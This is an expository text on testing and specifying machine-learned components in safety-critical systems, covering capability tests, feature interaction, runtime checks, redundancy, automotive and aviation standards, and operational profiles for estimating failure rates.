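Engineers also write down expectations that they know the model will sometimes break. In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) call these capabilities, meaning fine-grained behaviours that people expect of a model. Testers measure a failure rate for each capability and look for the ones where the model does systematically badly, rather than treating every mistake as a bug. For a pedestrian detector, Yang and colleagues suggest recognising people in wheelchairs, coping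 with extreme weather and detecting people of all ages. To test these, a tester could collect new photographs of wheelchair users, add rain to sunny images, and split the existing test data by age.

The practice comes from testing language software, where the best-known method is CheckList. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ask testers to fill in a grid. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation or names, and each column is one of three types of test:

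- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. To test negation in a program that rates the sentiment of a text, a tester fills a template such as "I didn't love the food" with different verbs and nouns.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city's name with another.
- A directional test makes a change whose effect should go one way. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint about an airline shouldn't make its rating more positive.

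Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on commercial sentiment products in late 2019. On sentences like "The food is not poor", Google's product failed 54.2 percent of the time, Amazon's 29.4 percent and Microsoft's 18.8 percent. Those products are long out of date. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, also failed simple negation tests even though they were 91.5 and 93.9 percent accurate on the sentences with negation in a standard test set, so high accuracy on such a set doesn't show that a model handles simple negation. The 54 percent failure rate on template sentences can't be read as the failure rate in use either, because customers don't write their reviews from templates.

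The grid helps people find problems. In a two-hour experiment with 18 practitioners, those who had a list of capabilities and the template tool found an average of 6.2 bugs that they rated worth investigating, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither. Each group had only six people. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) has since applied this kind of software testing to in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

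Yang and colleagues tested whether capability results also help predict how a model will perform on inputs outside the tests. They trained 100 versions of a sentiment model to similar accuracy on reviews of home and kitchen products, then measured their accuracy on ten other kinds of review, such as film reviews. Adding the results for eight capabilities improved the prediction of a model's accuracy on five of the ten. Results on random slices of the data gave no similar improvement. The capabilities were crude, since the negation test included any review containing "not" or "n't", about half of them. Better tests might predict more, but a carmaker can't rely on a correlation that appears in half the cases to predict how a detector will behave in a situation nobody tested.

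A partial specification doesn't cover capabilities that nobody thought of, and testers keep finding new ones. In a five-hour session with Ribeiro and colleagues, the team behind Microsoft's product proposed tests that the researchers hadn't considered, such as sentiment inside hashtags like "#IHateYou". The three commercial products also passed simple fairness tests with sentences such as "I am a black woman", but Ribeiro and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the products fair. Somebody also has to decide how much failure is acceptable. "Recognise people in wheelchairs" becomes a competency requirement for one group of demands once it has a failure threshold and operating conditions.

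### Specifications for language-model systems

Users of language models usually specify the task in a prompt written in ordinary English. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish a statement specification, which describes the task, from a solution specification, which describes how to check an answer. A prompt can describe the task clearly without giving the user a way to check the result.

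| Prompt | Is the task clear? | Can an average user check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Solve x³ − x = 0 | Yes | Yes, by substituting it into the equation |
| What is the longest river in the world? | Yes | Not without looking it up |
| How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris? | No, but the user can clarify which cities and what transport | Not from the prompt |
| Write a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style | No, and it is hard to see how to make it so | No |

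Even the equation is a less clear-cut example than Stoica and colleagues suggest. Substitution confirms that x = 1 is a solution, but 0 and −1 are also solutions, so an incomplete answer would pass the check unless the user knows to expect three.

Most software relies on weaker checks. Suppose a user asks a language model for a program that counts how often "The" occurs in a file. The prompt should make clear whether "the" counts, and the user can add a few files with known counts as tests. These tests cover only those files. A developer can also write a condition that every output must meet. After a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a late-model Chevrolet for one dollar, Stoica and colleagues proposed a rule that any offer must be above a minimum price. This rule would block the one-dollar sale but not a false promise about the warranty. Many developers also require answers in a fixed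 format, a service requirement that mostly doesn't constrain the content.

Several methods look for ambiguity by comparing different readings of the same text. Stoica and colleagues suggest generating several answers to a prompt and showing the user where they differ. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use a language model to translate written safety requirements for dialysis machines into formal logic, several times each. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then checks whether the translations of each requirement are equivalent. If they aren't, the wording probably allows more than one reading. Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, propose a tool that would show an engineer concrete scenarios in which the readings differ and let the engineer reject the wrong readings.

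Agreement among answers doesn't reliably show whether a question is clear. Stoica and colleagues note that a clear question can have several right answers, as when two driving routes take the same time, and a model can misread an ambiguous sentence the same way every time. Removing ambiguity also improves only the description of the task. A user who asks clearly for the driving time from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, still can't tell from the prompt whether the answer is right. For open-ended work such as giving advice or writing a poem, people can write checks for the format and some forbidden content, but on every input these checks miss most of what makes an answer good.

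### Why passing every partial specification does not bound the failure rate

Suppose the carmaker has written partial specifications that together settle the right answer in 70 percent of braking situations, and that the detector never fails in any of them. Its overall failure rate is

p = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × u

where u is its failure rate in the other 30 percent. A detector with u = 0.02 fails on 0.6 percent of all demands, well within the 1.5 percent that the carmaker allows. A detector with u = 0.4 fails on 12 percent, eight times too many. Both pass every test derived from the specifications, so the carmaker can conclude only that p is at most 30 percent.

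Even that limit holds only if the specifications fully determine the correct answer in the situations they cover, and many don't. A car that doesn't accelerate may still be going too fast, and an answer that stays the same when the brightness changes may have been wrong before the change. If all the specifications were like this, a component could pass them and still have any failure rate, up to 100 percent for a detector that never reports anybody.

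Writing more specifications helps if they cover more of the situations that occur on the road. If they determined the correct answer in 99 percent of braking situations and the detector never failed in those, it could fail on at most 1 percent of demands and would meet the target. But engineers tend to think of common situations first, and the man kneeling to tie his shoe is likely to be in the last 1 percent. The carmaker would also have to know that the specifications cover 99 percent of situations. That share can't be determined from test counts, because a generator will produce 1,000 images of a situation whether it occurs every day or once in ten years. Mavridou and colleagues plan to measure which features from a list appear in a set of test images. This would show which features are missing from the set, but not how often each one occurs in traffic.

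## How a missing specification changes system design

A carmaker has to build an emergency brake around a detector that will sometimes miss people, in situations that nobody can list in advance. Engineers usually build a large system by splitting it into components, specifying each one, and reasoning that the whole will work if every component meets its specification. They can't reason this way about the brake, because the detector has no functional specification. For the same reason, they can't be sure that a better detector will make a better brake, and after a failure they may not be able to tell which component caused it.

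### Finding the faulty component and replacing it

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares a tax program with a program that captions photographs. The tax program has separate components for taxable income, deductions and the text of the return. Each has a specification, so a developer can trace a wrong return to the component that caused it. Fixing that component can't make the program less correct, though it may expose a bug it was hiding in another component.

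The image-captioning program that Nushi and colleagues studied in 2017 has three learned models. A detector looks for 1,000 kinds of object and gives each a confidence score. A language model then writes 500 plausible sentences using some of the detected words, without seeing the picture. A ranker compares the sentences with the picture and picks one. For one photograph, the program produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the language model had written an odd sentence about it that came 108th of the 500, and the ranker had picked that sentence. All three models did badly, but there is no specification of how the language model should treat a low-confidence word, so nobody can say which model was at fault. A team that could improve only one model wouldn't know which to choose.

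Another photograph, of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, was captioned "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, removing the computer and giving full confidence to everything actually in the photograph. The new caption was worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear when there was no person. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the higher score for "glasses" favoured sentences about glasses, which the language model associates with people rather than bears.

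The same thing could happen to the emergency brake. Suppose the old detector places people two metres farther away than they are, and the brake engineers have tuned the controller to brake two metres early. A new detector that measures distance correctly would make the car brake too soon, even though the new detector does better on every test of the detector alone.

Two captions from one old program show that this can happen, but not how often. Better evidence is scarce because researchers mostly evaluate models in isolation. The National Academies call this learner-centric evaluation and contrast it with application-centric evaluation, which tests the whole system in the setting where people will use it. They found little in the research literature, standards or engineering practice on how to do application-centric evaluation of systems that include a model.

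### The older problem of feature interaction

Kästner and colleagues argue that software engineers have faced this difficulty before. In the early 1990s, telephone companies were adding features such as call forwarding and call waiting. Each worked on its own, but when a call came in on a busy line, both tried to handle it. Engineers call it a feature interaction when components that work as intended separately do something unintended together.

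A simple example is a blog with two plugins. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiling face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it turns the end of the weather tag into a face, so the weather plugin no longer recognises the tag. Neither programmer could have prevented this by specifying their own plugin better. If both plugins required the original text as input, no blog could run them together. If each had to cope with any change another plugin might make, its programmer could guarantee almost nothing about the result.

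Physical systems are harder still. Kästner and colleagues quote Jackson as saying that "the physical world has no compositionality". For example, a heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window all affect a room's temperature, and a full specification of the heater's effect would have to include the layout of the house and the movement of the air.

Ordinary software is rarely as well specified as the tax program. Most specifications are informal texts that cover only part of the behaviour and omit side effects, and many components have no specification at all. Engineers still divide systems into components, because nobody can keep a large system in mind, and the result usually works. Kästner and colleagues conclude that learned components make an existing problem worse, and that designers should try the remedies already in use, such as testing the assembled system, isolating components so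 that they can affect each other only through a few channels, and deciding beforehand how to settle conflicts.

In a self-driving car, for instance, the cruise control, the emergency brake and the map may each give a different speed. The designers can make the car always use the lowest, without knowing why the speeds differ. Such a rule is useful because there are too many possible interactions to examine. The version of Baidu's self-driving system Apollo that Kästner and colleagues describe had 18 learned models, which makes 153 pairs and more than 260,000 combinations of two or more. But the rule assumes that slower is safer, which is false when the car makes a needless emergency stop on a motorway.

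The comparison with feature interaction works better for preventing problems than for diagnosing them. Once somebody notices the mangled weather tag, a developer can explain exactly what happened and fix it by running the smiley plugin last. Engineers can in principle write down a missing specification when they need one and use it to assign blame or renegotiate who does what, as Kästner and colleagues point out, but nobody can do that for the blender caption.

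Some teams avoid combining models by training a single network to map camera images directly to a steering angle. Such a network has no internal interfaces where models could conflict, but this also leaves engineers nowhere inside it to add checks.

### Narrowing the operating domain

The simplest design response is to use the component in fewer situations. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system should work, such as city streets in daylight at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Suppose the detector misses 1 percent of the people who step out by day and 6 percent of those who step out at night, and a fifth of all demands come at night. Its overall miss rate is

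0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.02

which is above the 1.5 percent that the carmaker allows. If the carmaker switches the brake off at night, the rate falls to 1 percent and the detector passes.

However, a lower failure rate within a smaller domain doesn't by itself mean fewer accidents, and the people on the road may be worse off. Out of 1,000 demands, the unrestricted brake misses 20 people, who then depend on the driver's reactions. The restricted brake misses only 8 but ignores the 200 who step out at night, so 208 people depend on the driver. Switching the brake off at night can still be right, for example if the detector causes a lot of needless braking in the dark.

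The car also has to detect when it has left the domain. A clock and a speed sensor can check some conditions, but detecting fog or heavy rain usually requires a camera and another learned component. The National Academies point out that such a component makes mistakes of its own. To train it, engineers need examples of all the ways a car could leave the domain, so that the examples "surround" it. They then have to choose a setting that catches essentially every departure without too many false alarms. Nobody can check before deployment whether the examples were representative.

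Unfamiliar things also turn up inside the domain, such as a new kind of vehicle on a sunny street. The National Academies want each learned component to have a novelty detector that raises an alarm when the input is too unlike the training data. They warn that novelty detection will never be perfect either. A classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its training classes apart. If colour never helped with that, the network may not represent colour at all, and the detector will then miss an object that is unusual only in its colour.

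### Checks and fallbacks around the learned component

Engineers can also surround the learned component with parts they can specify. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a monitor with three guards, one each for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The description comes from their templates for safety arguments, written for the British defence laboratory Dstl. In the emergency brake, an environment guard could detect fog, a health guard a frozen camera, and a behaviour guard commands that make no sense.

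Control is the easier place for a behaviour guard, because engineers can often describe a dangerous command in terms of distances and speeds. Suppose a learned planner chooses the car's speed. A car that travels at speed v, starts braking after a delay t and slows down at a rate a needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

to stop. At 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, d is 2.8 + 13.8, or about 16.6 metres. A few lines of ordinary code can overrule the planner whenever the radar reports an obstacle in the car's path that is closer than d. Jackson would accept this as a specification, because it mentions only readings that reach the computer and commands that leave it.

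The check treats every obstacle alike, so it doesn't need a definition of "pedestrian", but the car will also brake for a metal plate that reflects the radar or a parked van on the outside of a bend. If the engineers make the check less sensitive to avoid this, the car will also brake for fewer pedestrians. They could use the learned detector to distinguish people from metal plates, but then the detector's mistakes would affect the check too.

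Perception is harder to check because no sensor reading supplies the right answer while the car is driving. A program can still look for inconsistencies. A person 10 metres ahead in one image should still be there in the next, a twentieth of a second later, and the height of the box around the person should fit the distance. These checks catch a detection that flickers on and off, but not a kneeling man whom the detector misses in every image.

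When a check fails or the detector is uncertain, the system needs a safe response. The National Academies give the example of a camera that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down as it approaches, which gives the camera a better view, and at night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is new to the system and looks able to move, the car should keep well away from it. These responses work when the object is seen early, but an emergency brake often has about a second to act. The National Academies also caution that added safeguards may not fully make up for a model that has degraded or can't recognise what it sees. A safeguard reduces the failure rate only if it works in the cases the detector gets wrong.

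### Why two detectors are not twice as safe

The same condition applies to a second detector. One of the engineers whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed relied on several algorithms and sensors being unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If each of two channels fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of demands. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why this is usually too optimistic. They were studying programs that separate teams write for the same task, and their explanation was that some demands are harder than others for everybody.

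Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10 percent of those and never on the rest. Each channel then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of all demands, or 1 in 1,000, as before. Suppose also that on any particular hard demand, the failure of one channel makes the failure of the other no more likely. Both then fail on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of all demands, or 1 in 10,000. The second channel makes the system ten times as reliable, when the assumption of independence promised a factor of a thousand.

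In general, let θ be the chance that a channel fails on a particular demand. It varies from demand to demand, and its average is p, the channel's probability of failure on demand. The chance that both channels fail is the average of θ², which is

p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how unevenly the difficulty is spread. In the example p² is 0.000001 and the variance is 0.000099, so nearly all the joint failures come from the variance. Only if every demand is equally hard does the variance disappear and leave the p² of the simple calculation. The table keeps each channel at 1 failure in 1,000 and changes only how concentrated the failures are.

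| Share of demands that are hard | Each channel's failure rate on hard demands | Each channel fails on | Both fail on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, the second detector adds nothing because it has the same blind spot as the first. This can happen when both are networks trained on images that contain no wheelchair users.

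A pair of channels is much more reliable when different demands are hard for each. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to channels built in different ways. In the extended model, the variance is replaced by a covariance, which measures whether the same demands are hard for both channels and can be zero or negative. A man in a dark coat at night is hard for a camera to detect but not especially hard for radar, so a camera and a radar should share fewer failures than two cameras. They still share some, since neither can detect a child behind a parked van.

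A second channel also affects false alarms. If either channel can trigger the brakes and each causes one needless hard braking in 100,000 kilometres, the car may brake needlessly up to twice in that distance, which is double the carmaker's limit. If both channels have to agree, needless braking becomes rarer, but the car misses every person that either channel misses.

### Dividing a target among components that fail together

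The detector's 1.5 percent is its share of the 2 percent of demands on which the whole system may fail. Engineers can safely add up such shares only if the car brakes in time whenever every component works as required. They can ensure this for the emergency brake by working out from the controller and the brakes how early detection must happen. Nobody could do the same for the captioning program, where a perfect detector produced a worse caption.

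Now suppose the carmaker uses two detectors, either of which can trigger the brakes, so that together they may miss 1.5 percent. If their misses were independent, each could miss √0.015, or about 12 percent. But suppose the misses all fall within the hardest 5 percent of situations. If each detector misses a share θ of those, then

0.05 × θ² = 0.015

so θ is about 0.55, and each detector may miss only 0.05 × 0.55, or 2.7 percent, of all demands. An engineer who assumed independence would accept two detectors that each find 88 percent of people, when each needs to find more than 97 percent.

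The overlap between the two sets of misses is a property of the pair. A camera supplier and a radar supplier can both meet their contracts without either knowing how often their products fail together, so the carmaker has to measure it by testing the two on the same demands. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) treats as open research questions how to break a measure for the whole system down into measures for its parts, and whether guarantees about the parts can combine into one about the whole.

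Even for a single detector, the carmaker has some choice about the accuracy target. The National Academies describe this choice as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the error rate that remains and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. Engineers can train a model on increasing amounts of data, plot its accuracy and estimate from the curve how much more data a given target would need. If going from 98 to 98.5 percent accuracy takes a million more labelled images, adding a radar may be cheaper.

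The National Academies also recommend setting separate error-rate targets for different situations. Engineers would split the operating domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and require lower error rates where mistakes do more harm. They would then collect enough training data to meet the target for each scenario. This prevents good performance in common scenarios from offsetting failures in rare ones, but only for scenarios that the engineers have identified.

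### How much of ISO 26262 survived

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki examined how much of the car industry's safety practice would still work for learned components. ISO 26262 then listed 83 software methods, from coding guidelines to types of test. The standard assigns each safety requirement one of four levels according to risk, and at each level it may recommend or highly recommend a method. Salay and Czarnecki judged whether engineers could still apply each verification and testing method if the software had no specification, or if they couldn't interpret how it works. They counted a highly recommended method twice and a recommended one once, calculated the usable share at each level and averaged the four results.

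| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but engineers can't interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

Without a specification, about half of verification methods and about half of testing methods can't be used. Verification loses even more when engineers can't understand the program, because it includes inspections and walkthroughs, which require reading it. Testing is hardly affected by this, because a tester needs only inputs, outputs and expected results.

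A neural network for detecting pedestrians usually has both problems, and the table doesn't cover that case. Removing a second condition can't make a method usable again, so the shares for such a network are at most 26 percent for verification and 52 percent for testing. The scores are based on two researchers' judgement and measure how many methods remain, not how much safety is lost. Ten of the 83 methods detect and handle errors while the system runs. Salay and Czarnecki count these as fault tolerance, which can help compensate for a faulty component, but they regard verification and testing as the core of the standard's approach.

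### What the standards ask for in 2026

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, but a detector may miss a kneeling man even when no part is broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, published in 2022, covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", which include both inadequate performance and an inadequate specification. It applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to understand the surroundings, such as emergency intervention systems. A carmaker therefore has to treat gaps in the specification as a possible source of danger and look for them during design, testing and use. A second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

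ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals directly with learned components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers the risk that a vehicle will behave dangerously because of shortcomings in an AI component's output or errors in its software or hardware. In the draft, ISO described a framework for deriving safety requirements, judging data quality, containing failures through architectural measures, and providing evidence for a safety argument. Checks, fallbacks and redundant channels are examples of such architectural measures.

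ISO has already marked ISO PAS 8800 for revision. In October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define the vocabulary for a planned series of full standards. Work on a technical report about applying ISO PAS 8800 to particular cases began in June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* from the German standards body DIN.

In aviation, engineers traditionally refine the requirements on an aircraft step by step into requirements on each part. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) concedes that this process may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. EASA asks for evidence that the system performs its function safely within a declared operating domain, that the data is representative, and that tests cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions.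 It also asks how the operator will notice when performance gets worse. EASA says that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough unless that person's role is workable. It proposes that an AI tool that aviation companies use in their work may not need its own approval if somebody checks its outputs fully and independently, but should need approval if people rely on it without such a check.

Much of the European framework is still a proposal. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. In June 2026 the agency released draft technical guidance, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends earlier guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error,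 and to operations with no person present.

Certification work has mostly concentrated on models whose training ends before they enter service. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers from companies including Airbus, Thales and Renault, covers only such models and lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges. The US Federal Aviation Administration likewise separates "learned AI" from "learning AI", which continues to change in use, and applies the certification principles in its roadmap to learned AI.

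The aviation industry's own standard for machine learning, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. In August 2025, the two bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming for June 2026. In December 2026 it is still a draft, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists 31 December as the target date. Companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

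## Building an operational profile

Testers run a system either to find faults or to estimate how often it will fail in use. To find faults, they pick cases that seem likely to go wrong, such as a child in a dark coat on a rainy night. To estimate a failure rate, they need cases in roughly the proportions found on the road. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, list both purposes as functions of system testing. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares the two purposes to driving lessons and the driving test. An instructor has the learner repeat whatever goes badly, while an examiner checks how the learner copes in something like ordinary traffic.

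### Why counting faults does not measure reliability

In the 1980s, Adams studied the faults found in nine large IBM software products. About a third of them each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of use. Such faults are discovered only because many customers run the same program. Across 10,000 installations, each fault causes about two failures a year.

Zhao calculates that removing 100 faults of this kind lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A program with 300 faults of the first kind is therefore more reliable than a program with three of the second.

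The same arithmetic applies to a trained detector, but we count the kinds of situation in which it fails, because it has no separate faults to count. Many testers of neural networks search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn that this search ignores how people will use the system, so testers may spend effort on images that are unrealistic or that the system will rarely encounter.

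Leaving as few defects as possible and giving users the most reliable program also lead to different test plans for conventional software. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2013) models a tester who has a fixed number of tests to divide among a program's modules. The plans differ because users may rarely use the module with the most defects.

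### Demands and their frequencies

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed the operational profile for software such as telephone switches. Musa and Ackerman treat the inputs to a running program as random and define the profile as a specification of those inputs and their relative frequencies. Testers then choose test cases in proportion to those frequencies.

*Reliability Testing Strategy* (Taylor-Sakyi, 2016) outlines Musa's steps for building an operational profile. Engineers list who or what triggers the system's operations, list the operations, and merge or split them where that helps testing. They then estimate how often each operation occurs and divide each rate by the total rate. The carmaker in the earlier example expects one demand on the emergency brake per 100,000 kilometres, or ten per million kilometres. If eight of those ten occur during the day and two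 at night, the profile is 0.8 for day and 0.2 for night.

The probability of failure on demand follows from the profile:

p = Σ P(x) × F(x)

The sum runs over all possible demands x. P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. If the system can respond differently to the same demand, F(x) is the probability that it fails on x. Nobody can list every braking situation, so engineers group them into classes, multiply each class's share by the failure rate within it, and add the results. With this profile, the detector that misses 1 percent of people by day and 6 percent at night has the 2 percent overall rate calculated earlier.

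Now suppose a nurse who works night shifts drives the same model of car, and half the demands on her brake come after dark. For her, p is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.06, or 3.5 percent. Both cars stay within the same operational design domain, which is city streets by day and night at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The domain defines which conditions the system must handle, and the profile adds how often each one occurs. A tester who covers the domain with 500 day scenes and 500 night scenes will report 3.5 percent, which is correct for the nurse but not for the average driver.

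Hans-Werner Wiesbrock, of the Berlin firm ITPower Solutions, gives a similar example in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, published in September 2026. A program that tells cats from dogs recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Two experienced testers each check its accuracy on 1,000 pictures.

| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
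| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Pictures in the German proportions | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the program's accuracy there is (3 × 85 + 4 × 95)/7, or 90.7 percent. If the customer had asked for 90 percent, the first tester would have passed the program and the second would have failed it. Both tested competently, and either could have reached the right figure by measuring cats and dogs separately and weighting the results by Germany's ratio of dogs to cats.

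Using the German figure in the profile also assumes that the program will receive pictures in the same three-to-four ratio as the animals themselves. But a camera on a street might record far more dogs, because dogs go for walks and many cats stay indoors. Similarly, the share of wheelchair users in the population is only a rough guide to how often one crosses in front of a car.

### Probabilistically extended ontologies

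Musa's steps suit a system with a list of operations, such as a cash machine. A pedestrian detector has only one operation, so its profile has to describe what is in front of the camera, including people, light, weather and the street. These conditions soon form too many combinations to estimate the probability of each one separately. Wiesbrock proposes computing the probabilities from a smaller number of facts, using what he calls a probabilistically extended ontology.

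An ontology here is a structured list of the things that can occur in the domain, their properties and the relations between them. Engineers divide each property into a few classes, such as strong, moderate, weak or calm for wind. Choosing one class for every property gives an abstract test case, such as a foggy winter morning with a weak wind, and every real situation falls into exactly one of these combinations. Engineers already divide inputs this way to test conventional software, but without attaching probabilities.

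The engineers then add the marginal distribution of each property, which states how often each class occurs regardless of the other properties. They can get many of these from public statistics, such as how often it rains heavily in Germany over a year. For some properties, a few parameters can replace a table. Wind speeds in Germany, for example, follow a Weibull distribution, a known family of curves, so software can recalculate the share of each class if the boundary between moderate and strong wind changes.

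Properties also depend on each other. The simplest dependencies are logical. For example, it doesn't snow in warm weather. Suppose it is cold 30 percent of the time and snows 10 percent of the time. If temperature and snow were independent, 7 percent of the test cases would combine snow with warm weather. Ruling out that combination while keeping both marginal distributions leaves only one possible joint distribution, in which 10 percent of cases are cold with snow, 20 percent are cold without snow, and 70 percent are warm without snow.

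| | Cold | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| No snow | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

Other dependencies are looser. Temperature rises towards midday and falls again, but not by the same amount every day. The engineer writes this as a function F(t), which gives a typical temperature for each time of day t. An algorithm then searches for a joint distribution of time and temperature that keeps both marginal distributions and makes the average of

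|T − F(t)|

as small as possible, where T is the actual temperature. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, because it resembles finding the least effort needed to move a pile of earth into a new shape. The solution ties temperature to time as closely as the marginal distributions allow, which is usually tighter than in reality. A noise setting therefore spreads some of the probability to neighbouring classes, again without changing the marginal distributions.

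Many joint distributions fit the same two marginal distributions and the same rough curve. The algorithm produces one of them, and the noise setting is a guess unless someone checks it against data, which Wiesbrock suggests doing with correlation tests. The method saves a lot of work, but engineers still have to find out whether, for example, children are rarer on the street in heavy rain, and by how much.

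The software computes a Bayesian network from all this, a diagram without loops in which the probabilities for each property depend on the properties that point to it. Engineers could write such a network by hand, but its probability tables grow quickly. If visibility has four classes and depends on five kinds of precipitation, four seasons and four times of day, its table has 320 entries. Splitting one kind of precipitation in two adds another 64. With the ontology, the engineer changes a few marginal frequencies and the software recalculates the table.

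To draw a test case from the network, the software picks a season, then a temperature that suits it, then precipitation that suits the temperature, and so on until the abstract test case is complete. It makes the test case concrete by picking exact values within the classes. If a vehicle's speed is "fast", meaning 50 to 150 kilometres an hour, the software might choose 87. A simulator can then turn the concrete test case into images for the system under test.

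Wiesbrock wants engineers to divide the properties into classes fine enough that the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. If the detector misses 2 percent of people under street lamps and 10 percent on unlit roads, the class "night" is too coarse. He admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically, since they would have to know where the system fails before testing it. He recommends making the model as fine as is practical, since he considers a rough approximation better than none.

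#### The train example

Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on self-driving trains that must detect obstacles near the track. He builds a railway line from three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a left or right turn. Lines may be urban, regional, freight or high-speed, and 40 percent are freight. High-speed lines have longer and straighter sections, which he expresses by ordering the line classes and marking the link "linear". He adds weather, signals, stations, woods, and roads that cross the track. The software then produces scenes such as a train approaching two crossings with a car on each road.

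The profile is still a sketch. The number of sections, the positions of the signals and the behaviour of the vehicles all follow uniform distributions, which modellers use when they lack better information. Vehicles change speed instantly and don't slow down near a crossing. An obstacle detector needs to notice cars that fail to slow down, so a profile for real use would have to include how often that happens. Wiesbrock names as the next step a detailed trial on a real AI system and a comparison with conventional methods.

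### Representative against combinatorial test sets

Two small experiments tested an earlier version of the method. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) compared it with combinatorial testing, which covers many combinations of properties with few test cases. Pairwise testing, for instance, requires every combination of two property values to appear at least once. It finds faults in conventional software efficiently, but it gives rare combinations much the same weight as common ones.

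One experiment tested an object detector on photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes. Each test set had the same number of photographs, chosen either at random or to cover all combinations of two, three or four properties. The more combinations a set had to cover, the less it resembled the original data, and none of the combinatorial sets reproduced the developer's quality figures.

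The other experiment used PETA, a set of pedestrian images labelled with attributes. The developer's accuracy figure for the network was about 0.955. Treating all attribute combinations alike when selecting images gave a clearly different result. Matching the frequency of each attribute separately brought the result much closer to the developer's figure, and it hardly mattered whether the frequencies came from the dataset or from web statistics and the researchers' own experience. Also modelling the dependencies between attributes brought the result closer still.

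This is encouraging for a carmaker that has to work from public statistics. But the researchers drew all the PETA test sets from the training data and judged them by how well they reproduced the developer's own figure. The experiment shows that a rough profile can recover the average over a known collection of images, though not that it would predict how often the network errs on a street, where people may look different from those in the collection.

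### Estimating a profile from recorded use

If the system or a similar one is already in use, engineers can estimate the profile from its records. Musa and Ackerman suggest special studies of existing systems to find the frequencies. For example, if a carmaker has 100,000 cars that each drive 1,000 kilometres a month, the fleet covers 100 million kilometres a month. At one braking situation per 100,000 kilometres, that gives about 1,000 braking situations a month.

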